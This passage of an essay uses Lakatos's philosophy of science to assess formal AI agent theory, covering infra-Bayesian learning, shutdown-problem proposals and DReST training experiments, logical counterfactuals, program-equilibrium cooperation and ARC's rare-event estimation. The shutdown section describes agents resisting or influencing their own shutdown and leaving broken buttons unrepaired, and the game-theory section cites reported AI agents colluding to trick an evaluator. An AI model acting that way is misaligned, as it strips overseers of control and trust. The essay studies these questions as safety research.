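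| In physics | In mathematics | In agent theory |
|---|---|---|
| A failed prediction | A counterexample, or a clash with an informal result | A definition with an unacceptable consequence |
| A confirmed novel prediction | A solved problem that meets Hallett's conditions | The same, if the formal problem matches the informal one |
| A repair with no new predictions | Monster-barring, or conditions that only remove exceptions | A new definition that only removes the awkward case |

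The middle row obscures a difference in where the risk lies. In physics, prediction and confirmation are separate steps, whereas a mathematical proof serves as both. In agent theory, the uncertain step comes after the proof, when someone asks whether the solved problem is the same one that people outside the programme had. Logical induction is a strong candidate on this test because Good and Savage had described the problem long before MIRI existed.

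Mathematics has no natural substitute for one part of the criterion, the risk of a failed prediction. The Marxists in Lakatos's example made predictions that turned out to be false, and that counted against them. Mathematicians who fail to solve a problem usually haven't predicted anything, and they can publish what they did solve. Researchers can voluntarily take on some of that risk by naming their problems in advance and saying what would count as a solution. MIRI listed its problems, but for several of them, working out what would count as a solution was part of the research.

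## Repairs to formal models of agents: ad hoc or fruitful

When a definition of an agent turns out to have an absurd consequence, researchers change the definition. The change may only remove the absurdity, or it may also solve problems that nobody had in mind when making it. Philosophers call a repair *ad hoc* (Latin for "for this") if it does too little beyond its immediate purpose. In his 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos distinguished three ways in which a repaired theory can deserve the label:

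- It has no consequences that its predecessor lacked.
- It has new consequences, but tests confirm none of them.
- It has new consequences and tests confirm some of them, but the repair does not come from the programme's positive heuristic.

Lakatos took the demands for new and confirmed consequences from Popper and added the demand about the heuristic himself. Elie Zahar, his colleague in London, used the same three senses of "ad hoc" in 1973. Votsis quotes Zahar's wording of the third sense in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within* (2016), a modification that "does not accord with the spirit of the heuristic of the programme". Lakatos's example of this sense was Max Planck's formula for heat radiation, which Planck first found by fitting a curve to the measurements and only later tried to derive.

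A repair can have a narrow purpose without being ad hoc in any of these senses. Niels Bohr claimed that his 1913 model of the atom predicted every line in the spectrum of hydrogen, but Pickering and Fowler had found a series of lines that the model did not allow. Bohr suggested that the lines came from helium atoms that had lost an electron, and correctly predicted that they would appear in a tube filled with helium and chlorine. He had also planned from the start to extend the model from hydrogen to more complicated atoms, so the repair was the next step in his programme.

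Votsis shows that new and confirmed consequences are not enough to make a repair fruitful. Suppose someone explains lightning by the anger of Zeus, and then adds the law of falling bodies. The combined theory has many confirmed consequences that the original lacked, but the story about Zeus is no better. The added consequences must therefore come from the repair itself. A real case is modified Newtonian dynamics, a theory of gravity without dark matter. Duerr and Wolf (2023), in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, grant that it predicts the rotation of galaxies very well, but judge it severely ad hoc because it fits badly with the rest of physics.

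The demand about the heuristic is the hardest to apply. Allan (2016) notes in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal* that Lakatos admitted one can identify a programme's hard core and positive heuristic only with hindsight.

For a formal model of an agent, the new consequences are either theorems, to which Hallett's conditions apply, or claims about trained systems, which experiments can test. The researchers who made the three sequences of repairs below do not judge their work in these terms and might dispute the verdicts.

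### A learner whose hypotheses are all false

The standard guarantees for a Bayesian learner depend on *realizability*, the condition that the true description of the world is among its hypotheses. Suppose instead that a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time or 30 per cent of the time, and starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds on the 70 per cent hypothesis by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. The odds on that hypothesis are therefore about 4,800 to 1 in favour when heads are ten ahead, and about 4,800 to 1 against when tails are ten ahead. A fair coin will keep returning to both positions, so the learner will repeatedly become almost certain of each false hypothesis and never settle on either.

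An embedded agent cannot simply add the missing hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the physical world performs far more computation than any agent inside it, so a family of hypotheses containing the exact truth would be too large to use.

Infra-Bayesianism instead changes what a hypothesis is. In Appel and Kosoy's version, a hypothesis M assigns to each action a a set M(a) of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. (The set has to be closed and convex, which means that it contains its boundary and every mixture of its members.) The value of an action is its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set:

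f(a) = the minimum, over all μ in M(a), of the expected reward of a under μ

The agent aims for the action with the highest minimum expected reward per round across the environments that M allows. Its regret after T rounds is T times that minimum, less the total reward it can expect to collect in the worst of those environments.

For example, suppose a delivery robot has two routes. According to M, route A succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and route B with a probability between 0.4 and 1. Route A has the better worst case, so the benchmark over 1,000 deliveries is 600 successes. An algorithm with a regret of at most 50 will average at least 550 successes, even if people in the street keep changing their behaviour in response to the robot.

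This agent improves on the Bayesian learner because its hypotheses can be true without being complete. "Route A succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time" may be true although it says nothing about route B or about why deliveries fail. Several such hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against every hypothesis on its list will do about as well as the best guarantee that any true one offers. This weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it, because the guarantee is worthless if the only true hypothesis on the list is that anything may happen.

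Kosoy and her colleagues used existing ideas. Statisticians had long used sets of probabilities to represent imprecise beliefs, and engineers had designed controllers for the worst case within a set. According to Appel and Kosoy, most earlier work on learning in this setting assumed the agent could train in an accurate simulation. They study agents that must learn from the world itself.

The theorems that followed are evidence that the repair was fruitful. Kosoy's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), deals with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. For one important class of these problems, the thesis gives a bound on regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The bound also grows with the square of Z, the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses.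 Appel and Kosoy reduced this dependence from Z² to Z, which matches the classical theory for precise hypotheses.

Appel and Kosoy's other main result concerns an agent that goes through T episodes in a world with finitely many states and actions, where nature chooses how the world responds within certain limits. This is mathematically the same as a game against an opponent with opposite interests, which researchers in multi-agent learning had already studied. Those researchers' bound on regret grew as T^(2/3), while Appel and Kosoy's grows as the square root of T. After a million episodes, those factors are 10,000 and 1,000.

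The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the new bound grows with the number of states S as S^(3/2), much faster than the old bound's S^(1/3). Ignoring constants, logarithms and a difference in how the two papers limit rewards, the new bound is lower only when the number of episodes T exceeds S⁷A, where A is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, that is 40 million episodes. The result still meets Hallett's conditions for progress in mathematics, because a theory designed for agents smaller than their world gave a better bound in the long run on a problem that other people had posed for their own reasons.

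The proof also uses MIRI's earlier work. To learn which hypotheses are true, the agent runs an imaginary prediction market, an idea Appel and Kosoy credit partly to the paper on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The odds therefore can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis, because its bettor would profit reliably and end up with more than the total wealth.

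The market's predictions can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overestimate rewards. Suppose the hypothesis says only that an option pays at least 0.7. If the option always pays 0.8 and the market keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction is too high but doesn't contradict the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimist, a bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. Accurate predictions would have been enough if each hypothesis were a single probability distribution. The pessimist is a patch, but the problem it solves arises directly from using sets of distributions, and the final bound explicitly includes the pessimist's effect on the guarantee.

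Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their upper and lower bounds do not meet, so they can tell which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at a reasonable rate, but often not the exact rate. They also acknowledge that their algorithms are not computationally efficient, and for the episodic problem they leave open whether any efficient algorithm achieves regret that grows as the square root of T. The lack of efficient algorithms matters a good deal because the theory started from the premise that agents have limited resources. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses computation for bandits.

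*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims a practical advantage for infra-Bayesian agents. However, this is to be expected, because the agents are designed to do well in the worst case. An advantage on a measure that wasn't built into their definition would be better evidence for the theory.

Infra-Bayesianism does not look ad hoc in any of Lakatos's three senses. It weakens an assumption that real agents cannot satisfy, in line with the programme's heuristic, and it has led to theorems about problems from outside the programme. But so far this is progress in learning theory. Appel and Kosoy's examples of possible uses are a household robot, a self-driving car and an investment portfolio, and their framework takes the reward function as known. In alignment, one of the main difficulties is that nobody knows how to write a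 reward function that captures what people want.

### An agent that accepts shutdown

An agent that maximises expected utility has a reason to resist being switched off, since it usually cannot achieve much once it is off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues asked for an agent that would cooperate with correction. Thorstad lists their four conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026): the agent should let its programmers alter it or turn it off, should not deceive or manipulate them, should tend to repair safety measures that break, and should preserve the programmers' control as the system changes.

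The repair they examined most closely is called *utility indifference*. The agent has a normal utility function N, and a function S that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the shutdown button, it receives N. If somebody does, it receives S plus a compensation c, which makes up the difference between what it expected from N without a press and what it expects from S after one. If p is the probability of a press, its expected utility is

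p × (expected S + c) + (1 − p) × expected N = expected N

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a press or by causing one.

That is also why the proposal fails. The agent plans as if nobody will press the button. If the button breaks and repairing it takes any resources, the agent will leave it broken. If a successor without a button takes slightly fewer resources to build, the agent will build that one. Soares and his colleagues recognised that the agent had no reason to pass on its shutdown behaviour, and concluded that none of the proposals they had considered met all their conditions.

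Utility indifference is a good example of an ad hoc repair. The compensation it gives the agent exists only to cancel one incentive, and the repair's further consequences were new failures.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, later asked which features of an agent cause the trouble. He imagined an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thorstad sets out the six assumptions of Thornley's main theorem. The agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it is also indifferent to shifting probability from one to the other. It plans by working backwards from what it would do later. It cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself. Under these assumptions,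 an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one.

The theorem does not cover an agent with no preference between the two prospects. But if the agent is merely indifferent in the ordinary sense, any small improvement to one prospect gives it a reason to care when shutdown happens. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a short run in which it scores 5 and a long run in which it scores 9. It prefers a short run scoring 6 to one scoring 5, so by transitivity it must also prefer the short run scoring 6 to the long one.

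Thornley's solution is to give the agent *incomplete* preferences. The agent has no preference between the short and long runs, and a small improvement to either does not create one. Under the resulting condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent prefers better results among runs of the same length but never has a preference between runs of different lengths. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) still called the plan the Incomplete Preferences Proposal; Thornley and colleagues now call it the POST-Agents Proposal.

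Thornley also proved that POST, together with some further conditions, implies Neutrality, which means roughly that the agent never accepts a loss to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown. Because the definition of POST covers only choices with certain outcomes, the theorem adds a conclusion about how the agent chooses between gambles.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether training can produce such agents. They count an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random, and they use a reward called DReST that encourages this. The agent makes 32 attempts at the same task. In attempt i its reward is

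λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (score ÷ best possible score for the chosen length)

where n is the number of earlier attempts in which it chose that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9, k is 2 and the agent has chosen the long run four times in a row, then another long run earns 0.81 of the usual reward and a short run about 1.23 times as much. The attempts all look the same to the agent, so it cannot keep track of its earlier choices. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible within that length.

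The first version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, from April 2026, reported that this training roughly halved the probability that a language model would influence its own shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Cullen and colleagues then found that some of the language-model results were partly due to the order in which the prompts listed the options. They repeated the experiments with larger models, random option order and time to reason before answering, and published the new results in an update on 7 October 2026.

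The training set for language models had 2,048 prompts. A typical prompt describes a task, such as analysing a dataset, and lets the model choose both when it will be shut down (after 50,000 or 100,000 timesteps) and whether to produce a better or a worse piece of work. Cullen and colleagues trained each model five times with DReST and five times with an ordinary reward for a high score. They then tested all the models on 500 prompts about unfamiliar tasks. The table shows how randomly the models chose between the two lengths of time, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing each half the time. Consistently choosing one length five times as often as the other would score 0.65.

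| Model | Untrained | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.231 | 0.031 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.759 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.118 | 0.058 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.880 |

The DReST models also chose the better piece of work almost every time, with usefulness scores of at least 0.990 out of 1. Smaller agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins in simple grid worlds behaved similarly. They scored about 0.75 for randomness, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. On unfamiliar grids, they were 11 or 17 per cent more useful than the ordinary-reward agents, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this improvement.

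These results show that the training works, but the reward directly favours random choice, so the researchers built that behaviour in. A test of Neutrality is more informative. In one prompt, the model has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35 per cent chance of a later one with a score of 9. It can write a script that changes the chances to 25 and 75 per cent, but doing so lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser should write it. A neutral agent should refuse, because its score would be lower at each shutdown time.

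None of the training prompts involved such a gamble, yet DReST reduced the share of answers that paid to influence shutdown in all four models, by between 5 and 20 percentage points compared with the ordinary reward. When the benefit of interfering was small, the reduction was between 17 and 27 points. Thornley's theorem predicted the direction of this effect, and Cullen and colleagues had not trained for it, which makes it the best candidate in the sequence for a novel success. The success is modest because the models still sometimes paid, which a fully neutral agent would never do. The models were also choosing only between described options and had no real power over when they would stop.

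One of Thorstad's two main criticisms concerns the theorem, which describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to do anything. His dog would like to eat things it finds on the street but drops them when told to. Similarly, an agent that learns that people want to shut it down might conclude that carrying on is dangerous, or it might care about their wishes. It would then not be indifferent to whether it had tampered with the button, so one of Thornley's assumptions would fail. This is a fair point about the theorem's reach, but the point helps only with agents that already respect people's wishes to some degree, whereas Thornley wants a safeguard for cases where that part of the training has gone wrong.

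Thorstad's other criticism is that POST makes agents less capable. In one grid world, an agent can press a button to delay shutdown by three steps and so collect a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press it, but a neutral agent does so only half the time. If the second coin were worth a thousand times as much, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time, and would still get a perfect score for usefulness, which Cullen and colleagues measure relative to the length chosen. They acknowledge that the expected score would be a more natural measure. Their reason for rejecting it is that an agent that did well on it would have to prefer longer runs, and such an agent is liable to resist shutdown. The cost that Thorstad identifies thus comes from the very property that is supposed to make the agent safe. Whether it is worth paying depends on how likely other agents are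 to resist. (Some theorists also argue that capable agents will tend to lose incomplete preferences, because they lead to wasteful choices.)

Another difficulty follows from the definition of Neutrality. A neutral agent does not spend effort or resources to make shutdown earlier or later. If its shutdown button breaks, a repair would take some effort and make early shutdown more likely, so the agent would probably leave the button broken unless the repair is part of its task. Utility indifference failed on the same point. Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem omits the condition about repairing safety measures, which Soares and his colleagues included in 2015. The problem has therefore become narrower, and part of the apparent progress comes from dropping that condition.

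Even so, the POST proposal is a better repair than utility indifference. It started from a theorem about which assumptions cause the trouble, it implied a testable property, and the test results partly supported the proposal. On present evidence, it is only slightly progressive as an answer to the narrower problem.

### Actions that the agent will not take

To choose well, an agent has to consider what would happen if it did things it will not do. This is easy if it treats its own action as an outside input to a model of the world. But an embedded agent is part of the world it models, and if it knows its own program, it may work out what it will do. "If I took the other option" then describes something logically impossible. Researchers call an account of such statements a theory of *logical counterfactuals*.

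In their work on embedded agency, Demski and Garrabrant use the *five-and-ten problem* to illustrate the difficulty. An agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it knows its own program and how the world works. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let φ be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

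1. Suppose φ is provable. Then, if the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. It does not take the ten. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if φ is provable, φ is true. The agent's own theory can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves φ, and the agent takes the five.

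Everything the agent has proved is true, but the definition of "what would happen" is faulty because it allows any consequence for an action the agent does not take.

The earliest well-known repair is called "playing chicken with the universe". It adds a rule that the agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. The agent can prove from the description of the world that taking the ten yields 10. If it could also prove that taking the ten yields 0, the two results together would prove that it does not take the ten. The new rule would then make it take the ten, so its theory would have proved something false. As long as the theory proves only truths, the agent cannot prove that taking the ten yields 0, and it takes the ten.

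This works in the original case but fails in Demski's Troll Bridge problem. There, the agent would benefit from crossing a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses only because its theory is contradictory. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing ends badly. It will then stay where it is unless the chicken rule forces it to cross. The rule applies only if the agent has proved that it will not cross, and if it then crosses, its theory is contradictory and the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing ends badly, crossing does end badly. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing ends badly, and it never crosses, although the troll would have let a consistent agent pass.

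A different approach replaces proofs with probabilities and makes the agent occasionally try each action at random. The agent learns what happens when it takes the ten because it sometimes does. But it learns only the results of taking the ten by accident, which may differ from the results of choosing it deliberately. Suppose another player cooperates only with agents that it expects to cooperate reliably. If an agent cooperates only by accident, once in a thousand rounds, the other player will refuse to cooperate each time, and the agent will conclude that cooperation does not benefit it.

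Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a different approach in 2017, *functional decision theory*, in which the agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere that procedure runs. This gives attractive answers when someone predicts the agent by simulating it. However, the theory needs an account of what else would change with the output, and Yudkowsky and Soares said they had no general one. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2019 that there may be no fact about which things run the same procedure. He imagined two calculators that are identical except that one shows a minus sign exactly where the other does not. Whether they perform the same calculation depends on how people read the sign.

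Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer largely avoid the question, because their agent learns from repeated trials and does not need to know what an untried action would have led to.

A sceptic can call the difficulty artificial, and is right about the systems that exist now. Engineers already build systems that treat their actions as inputs to a model, and none of these takes the five-dollar note because of Löb's theorem. The reply is that such a model is wrong about the agent's place in the world, and that the error may matter when others can read or copy the agent's program. The problem also arises outside MIRI's programme. Philosophers debate statements with impossible conditions, and on David Lewis's account all of them are true, which is the same defect that leads the agent to take the five.

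Agents that act on proofs did have one success, which was cooperating with each other. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so they do cooperate. The same theorem makes a single agent take the five. Nobody designed the chicken rule or random exploration to achieve this cooperation, and it depends on neither.

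As repairs to the definition of a counterfactual, those two are ad hoc in Lakatos's strictest sense. Each removes a troublesome case and produces little else, much like the pupil's monster-barring in defence of Euler's formula. Functional decision theory has more consequences, but only by assuming that the missing account exists. Lakatos did not object to such devices in principle. He let researchers temporarily quarantine an inconsistency while they got on with other work, and called stopgaps "harmless as long as they are clearly seen as problems, not as solutions". Demski and Garrabrant do present logical counterfactuals as an open problem. But the quarantine has lasted for more than a decade, and of the three sequences of repairs, this one has done the least to answer its question.

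## What would count as novel success for agent theory

Lakatos gave a programme credit for a successful prediction only if the prediction was novel. His colleagues revised the meaning of "novel" twice, and the later meanings suit agent theory better, because agent theorists seldom predict events that nobody has yet observed.

### From unknown facts to unused facts

At first Lakatos required that nobody knew the fact when the theory predicted it. One of his examples was Einstein's prediction that the apparent distance between two stars would be different during a solar eclipse than at night. According to Lakatos, nobody had thought to compare the two measurements before.

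By this rule, general relativity earned no credit for explaining the orbit of Mercury. The shift that Newton's mechanics left unexplained, about 43 arcseconds a century, was already well known. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In Einstein's theory, the extra shift in each orbit, measured in radians, is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. Scientists had measured all of these for other purposes. They give a shift of 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds with nothing left to adjust.

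Most physicists considered this excellent evidence for Einstein. Elie Zahar therefore proposed that a known fact should also count as novel if the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it and no rival predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some readers might find this change suspiciously ad hoc. But Lakatos and Zahar also used the revised criterion to explain why Copernicus's programme had rightly replaced Ptolemy's.

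They called the explanation of Mercury's orbit "an unintended by-product" of Einstein's programme, which is doubtful. By 1907 Einstein was already hoping to explain the orbit. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated the shift from a draft of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds, and he later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning the draft.

John Worrall, a student of Lakatos, offered a version that depends less on what a scientist had in mind. On his account, a fact used to build a theory cannot then support it. Einstein wanted to explain Mercury's orbit, but he did not need the figure of 43 arcseconds to derive his final equations, so the result still counts. The rule can also count some of a theory's successes and exclude others, as it does for modified Newtonian dynamics, a theory of gravity without dark matter. As Duerr and Wolf explain, its inventor built it to fit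 the observation that the outer parts of spiral galaxies rotate faster than their visible matter would suggest, so that observation gives it no support. But the theory also implies that every feature in a galaxy's distribution of light has a matching feature in its pattern of rotation, and this could count.

### Three conditions

None of these philosophers wrote about agent theory, but their rules suggest three conditions for a novel success there:

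- The result follows from the formal core, meaning the definitions and theorems, and not only from the informal argument around them.
- Nobody used the result to choose the definitions.
- Rival approaches did not already supply it.

Hallett's standard for mathematics largely overlaps with the last two conditions. The condition about the formal core is necessary because theorems about agents usually come with much informal reasoning. For example, the simple argument that an agent can achieve little once it is off already predicts that a trained system will resist shutdown, so if one does, a theorem on the subject deserves no credit unless it implies something more specific. The test is whether someone who had read only the informal argument would have made the same prediction.

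The condition about definitions is Worrall's rule. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their logical induction algorithm to have two properties and then derived ten others, so only those ten can count as novel. The rivals in the remaining condition include ordinary machine learning, economics and common sense, as well as other alignment work.

A success that meets the conditions could appear in four places:

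- **An independent mathematical problem.** Appel and Kosoy's improved bound for a type of game that others had already studied is an example. Mathematicians can check such a result without any interest in AI, but for the same reason it says little about whether the theory will help with safety.
- **A prediction about trained systems.** Here a theory can fail publicly. The difficulty is to derive the prediction from the theorems, since a real network rarely satisfies their assumptions exactly.
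- **A method that beats existing ones.** Engineers can adopt the method without accepting the philosophy behind it, although it may work for reasons unrelated to the theory.
- **An explanation of a known anomaly.** As with Mercury, the fact must already be awkward for rival approaches, and the theory must explain it without special adjustment.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so defection is the rational choice under standard game theory, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

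The problem changes if the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Moshe Tennenholtz later showed that two such programs are in equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by submitting a different program. But two such programs will defect against each other even if they differ only in a variable name. If each program instead simulated the other, the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end.

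A program that looks for proofs can avoid both difficulties. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes one called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot. Löb's theorem ensures that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though mutual defection looks just as consistent. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduced his proof and extended the work at a MIRI workshop. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

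FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect for a larger payoff. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table gives each program's payoff.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
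|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching program | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

PrudentBot's second check needs a slightly stronger theory than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects against a constant defector only because Peano arithmetic cannot prove the false statement that the defector cooperates. Proving that FairBot will defect therefore requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. Barasz and colleagues also showed that a program that acts only on what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour needs some check of this kind to both cooperate with FairBot and defect against a constant cooperator. It cannot do both if it considers only how the opponent will treat it.

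This result does well as a solution to an independent mathematical problem. It follows from a theorem, and game theorists had posed the problem for their own reasons. The researchers may have hoped for cooperation, since others had long argued that sufficiently similar reasoners should cooperate. That hope is no more damaging than Einstein's hope about Mercury, because FairBot's definition does not explicitly state how it will play against itself. The case for PrudentBot is weaker, because Barasz and colleagues designed it to defect against the constant cooperator. Howard and McAfee had already obtained mutual cooperation, so the new achievement was cooperation that does not require the programs to be written identically.

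Later work built on the result. FairBot may need to search through infinitely many proofs, and Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Barasz and colleagues had remarked that logicians already knew some bounded versions, but Critch's was new enough for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* to publish it in 2019. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* adds computer-checked proofs and settles an open problem about how two particular programs play each other.

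Caspar Oesterheld described a rival method, a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. The chain of simulations eventually ends, and two such programs cooperate without proving anything. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs of this kind also cooperate with proof-based ones. Löb's theorem is therefore not the only route to robust cooperation.

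None of this shows anything about real AI systems. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They pointed out that the exchange of source code is perfectly reliable in their setting and that the calculations might take impossibly long.

Language models can now read and write such programs, so researchers can look for the effect in practice. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could read the code of 239 strategies and tell which would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the code did not reveal the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when the researchers had scrambled nearly every name in the code.

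They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Each program played ten rounds and received its opponent's code as input. The models then saw the code and the results and wrote new programs, ten times in all. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models settled on variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

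The cooperation in these experiments is therefore poor evidence for the theorems. Tit for tat is common in the text that models learn from, and game theorists had understood for decades that it works because the game is repeated. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also did not have the programs prove anything about each other. A better test would use a single round, which rules out retaliation. It would check whether models cooperate with conditional cooperators whose code looks different from their own but defect against constant cooperators. PrudentBot would produce that pattern, while copy-matching and tit for tat would not.

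A possible anomaly also needs explaining. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* cites reports that in 2026 OpenAI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which seemed individually irrational. The theory offers a mechanism, since agents that know enough about each other can make their cooperation conditional. In the paper's simulations, giving programs more information about each other increased cooperation. But nobody has derived the agents' behaviour from what they knew about each other. If they shared a goal, they faced no dilemma and ending a run was no sacrifice. The theory's general advice, to limit what potential colluders know about each other, is also common sense. To earn credit, the theory would have to predict something more precise, such as how much agents must know about each other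 to collude.

### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, studies neural networks instead of idealised agents, but its agenda is just as formal. It has also set itself a standard that others can check, which is unusual in the field.

The target is to estimate how often a network will produce a catastrophic output, when such outputs are rare but a detector can recognise them. Engineers can run the network on random inputs and count the failures, but if one occurs only once in 10¹⁸ inputs, they will almost certainly never see it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests using the network's structure instead. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million probability, about three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying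 them gives 10⁻¹⁸.

ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that something similar is always possible. For every network there should be a short explanation of its structure, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own description, that allows an estimator to meet three requirements:

1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs. The user chooses ε, so a value of 0.01 allows the time for 10,000 runs.
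2. Its squared error is no larger than one would expect from averaging that many samples.
3. It is "mechanistic", which means that it works out the answer from the network's structure and does not generalise from examples.

In the first formulation, the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring accurate answers to a family of related questions, with the question chosen at random. This change was the opposite of monster-barring because it made the target harder to reach. "Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, so people may disagree about whether a future estimator qualifies, but anyone can check its speed and accuracy.

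In May 2026 ARC published results for networks with random weights, as they are before training. The method starts with the means, variances and correlations of the inputs and calculates what they imply for each layer in turn, including more complicated correlations when the user wants more accuracy. It never runs the network on an input. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) contains the proofs. For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, the running time needed to reach error ε grows as n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. This holds only at high accuracy, where sampling would need a number of samples that grows at least as fast as n² to match the method's error.

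According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the best versions of the method also beat sampling in tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was greater for rare events. With enough computation for a million samples, the method could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30 per cent. However, it often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not adapted the code to the hardware. They also trained a small network using the estimates in place of samples, but this did not beat ordinary training.

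This is a real success of the kind where a method outperforms existing ones. The guarantee follows from the mathematics, and the requirements for speed and accuracy were not derived from the solution. ARC had described the basic algorithm in 2022, but says it found the crucial improvements only after adopting the new target.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced its target only partly in advance, because it already had an experimental demonstration for random networks and a sketch of the proof when it published the principle in 2025. The main risk of failure is in trained networks, where the method does not yet work because it leaves out complicated correlations that training can make important. ARC had partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes further plans, which require tools that detect structure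 as training adds it to the weights and convert it into advice for the estimator.

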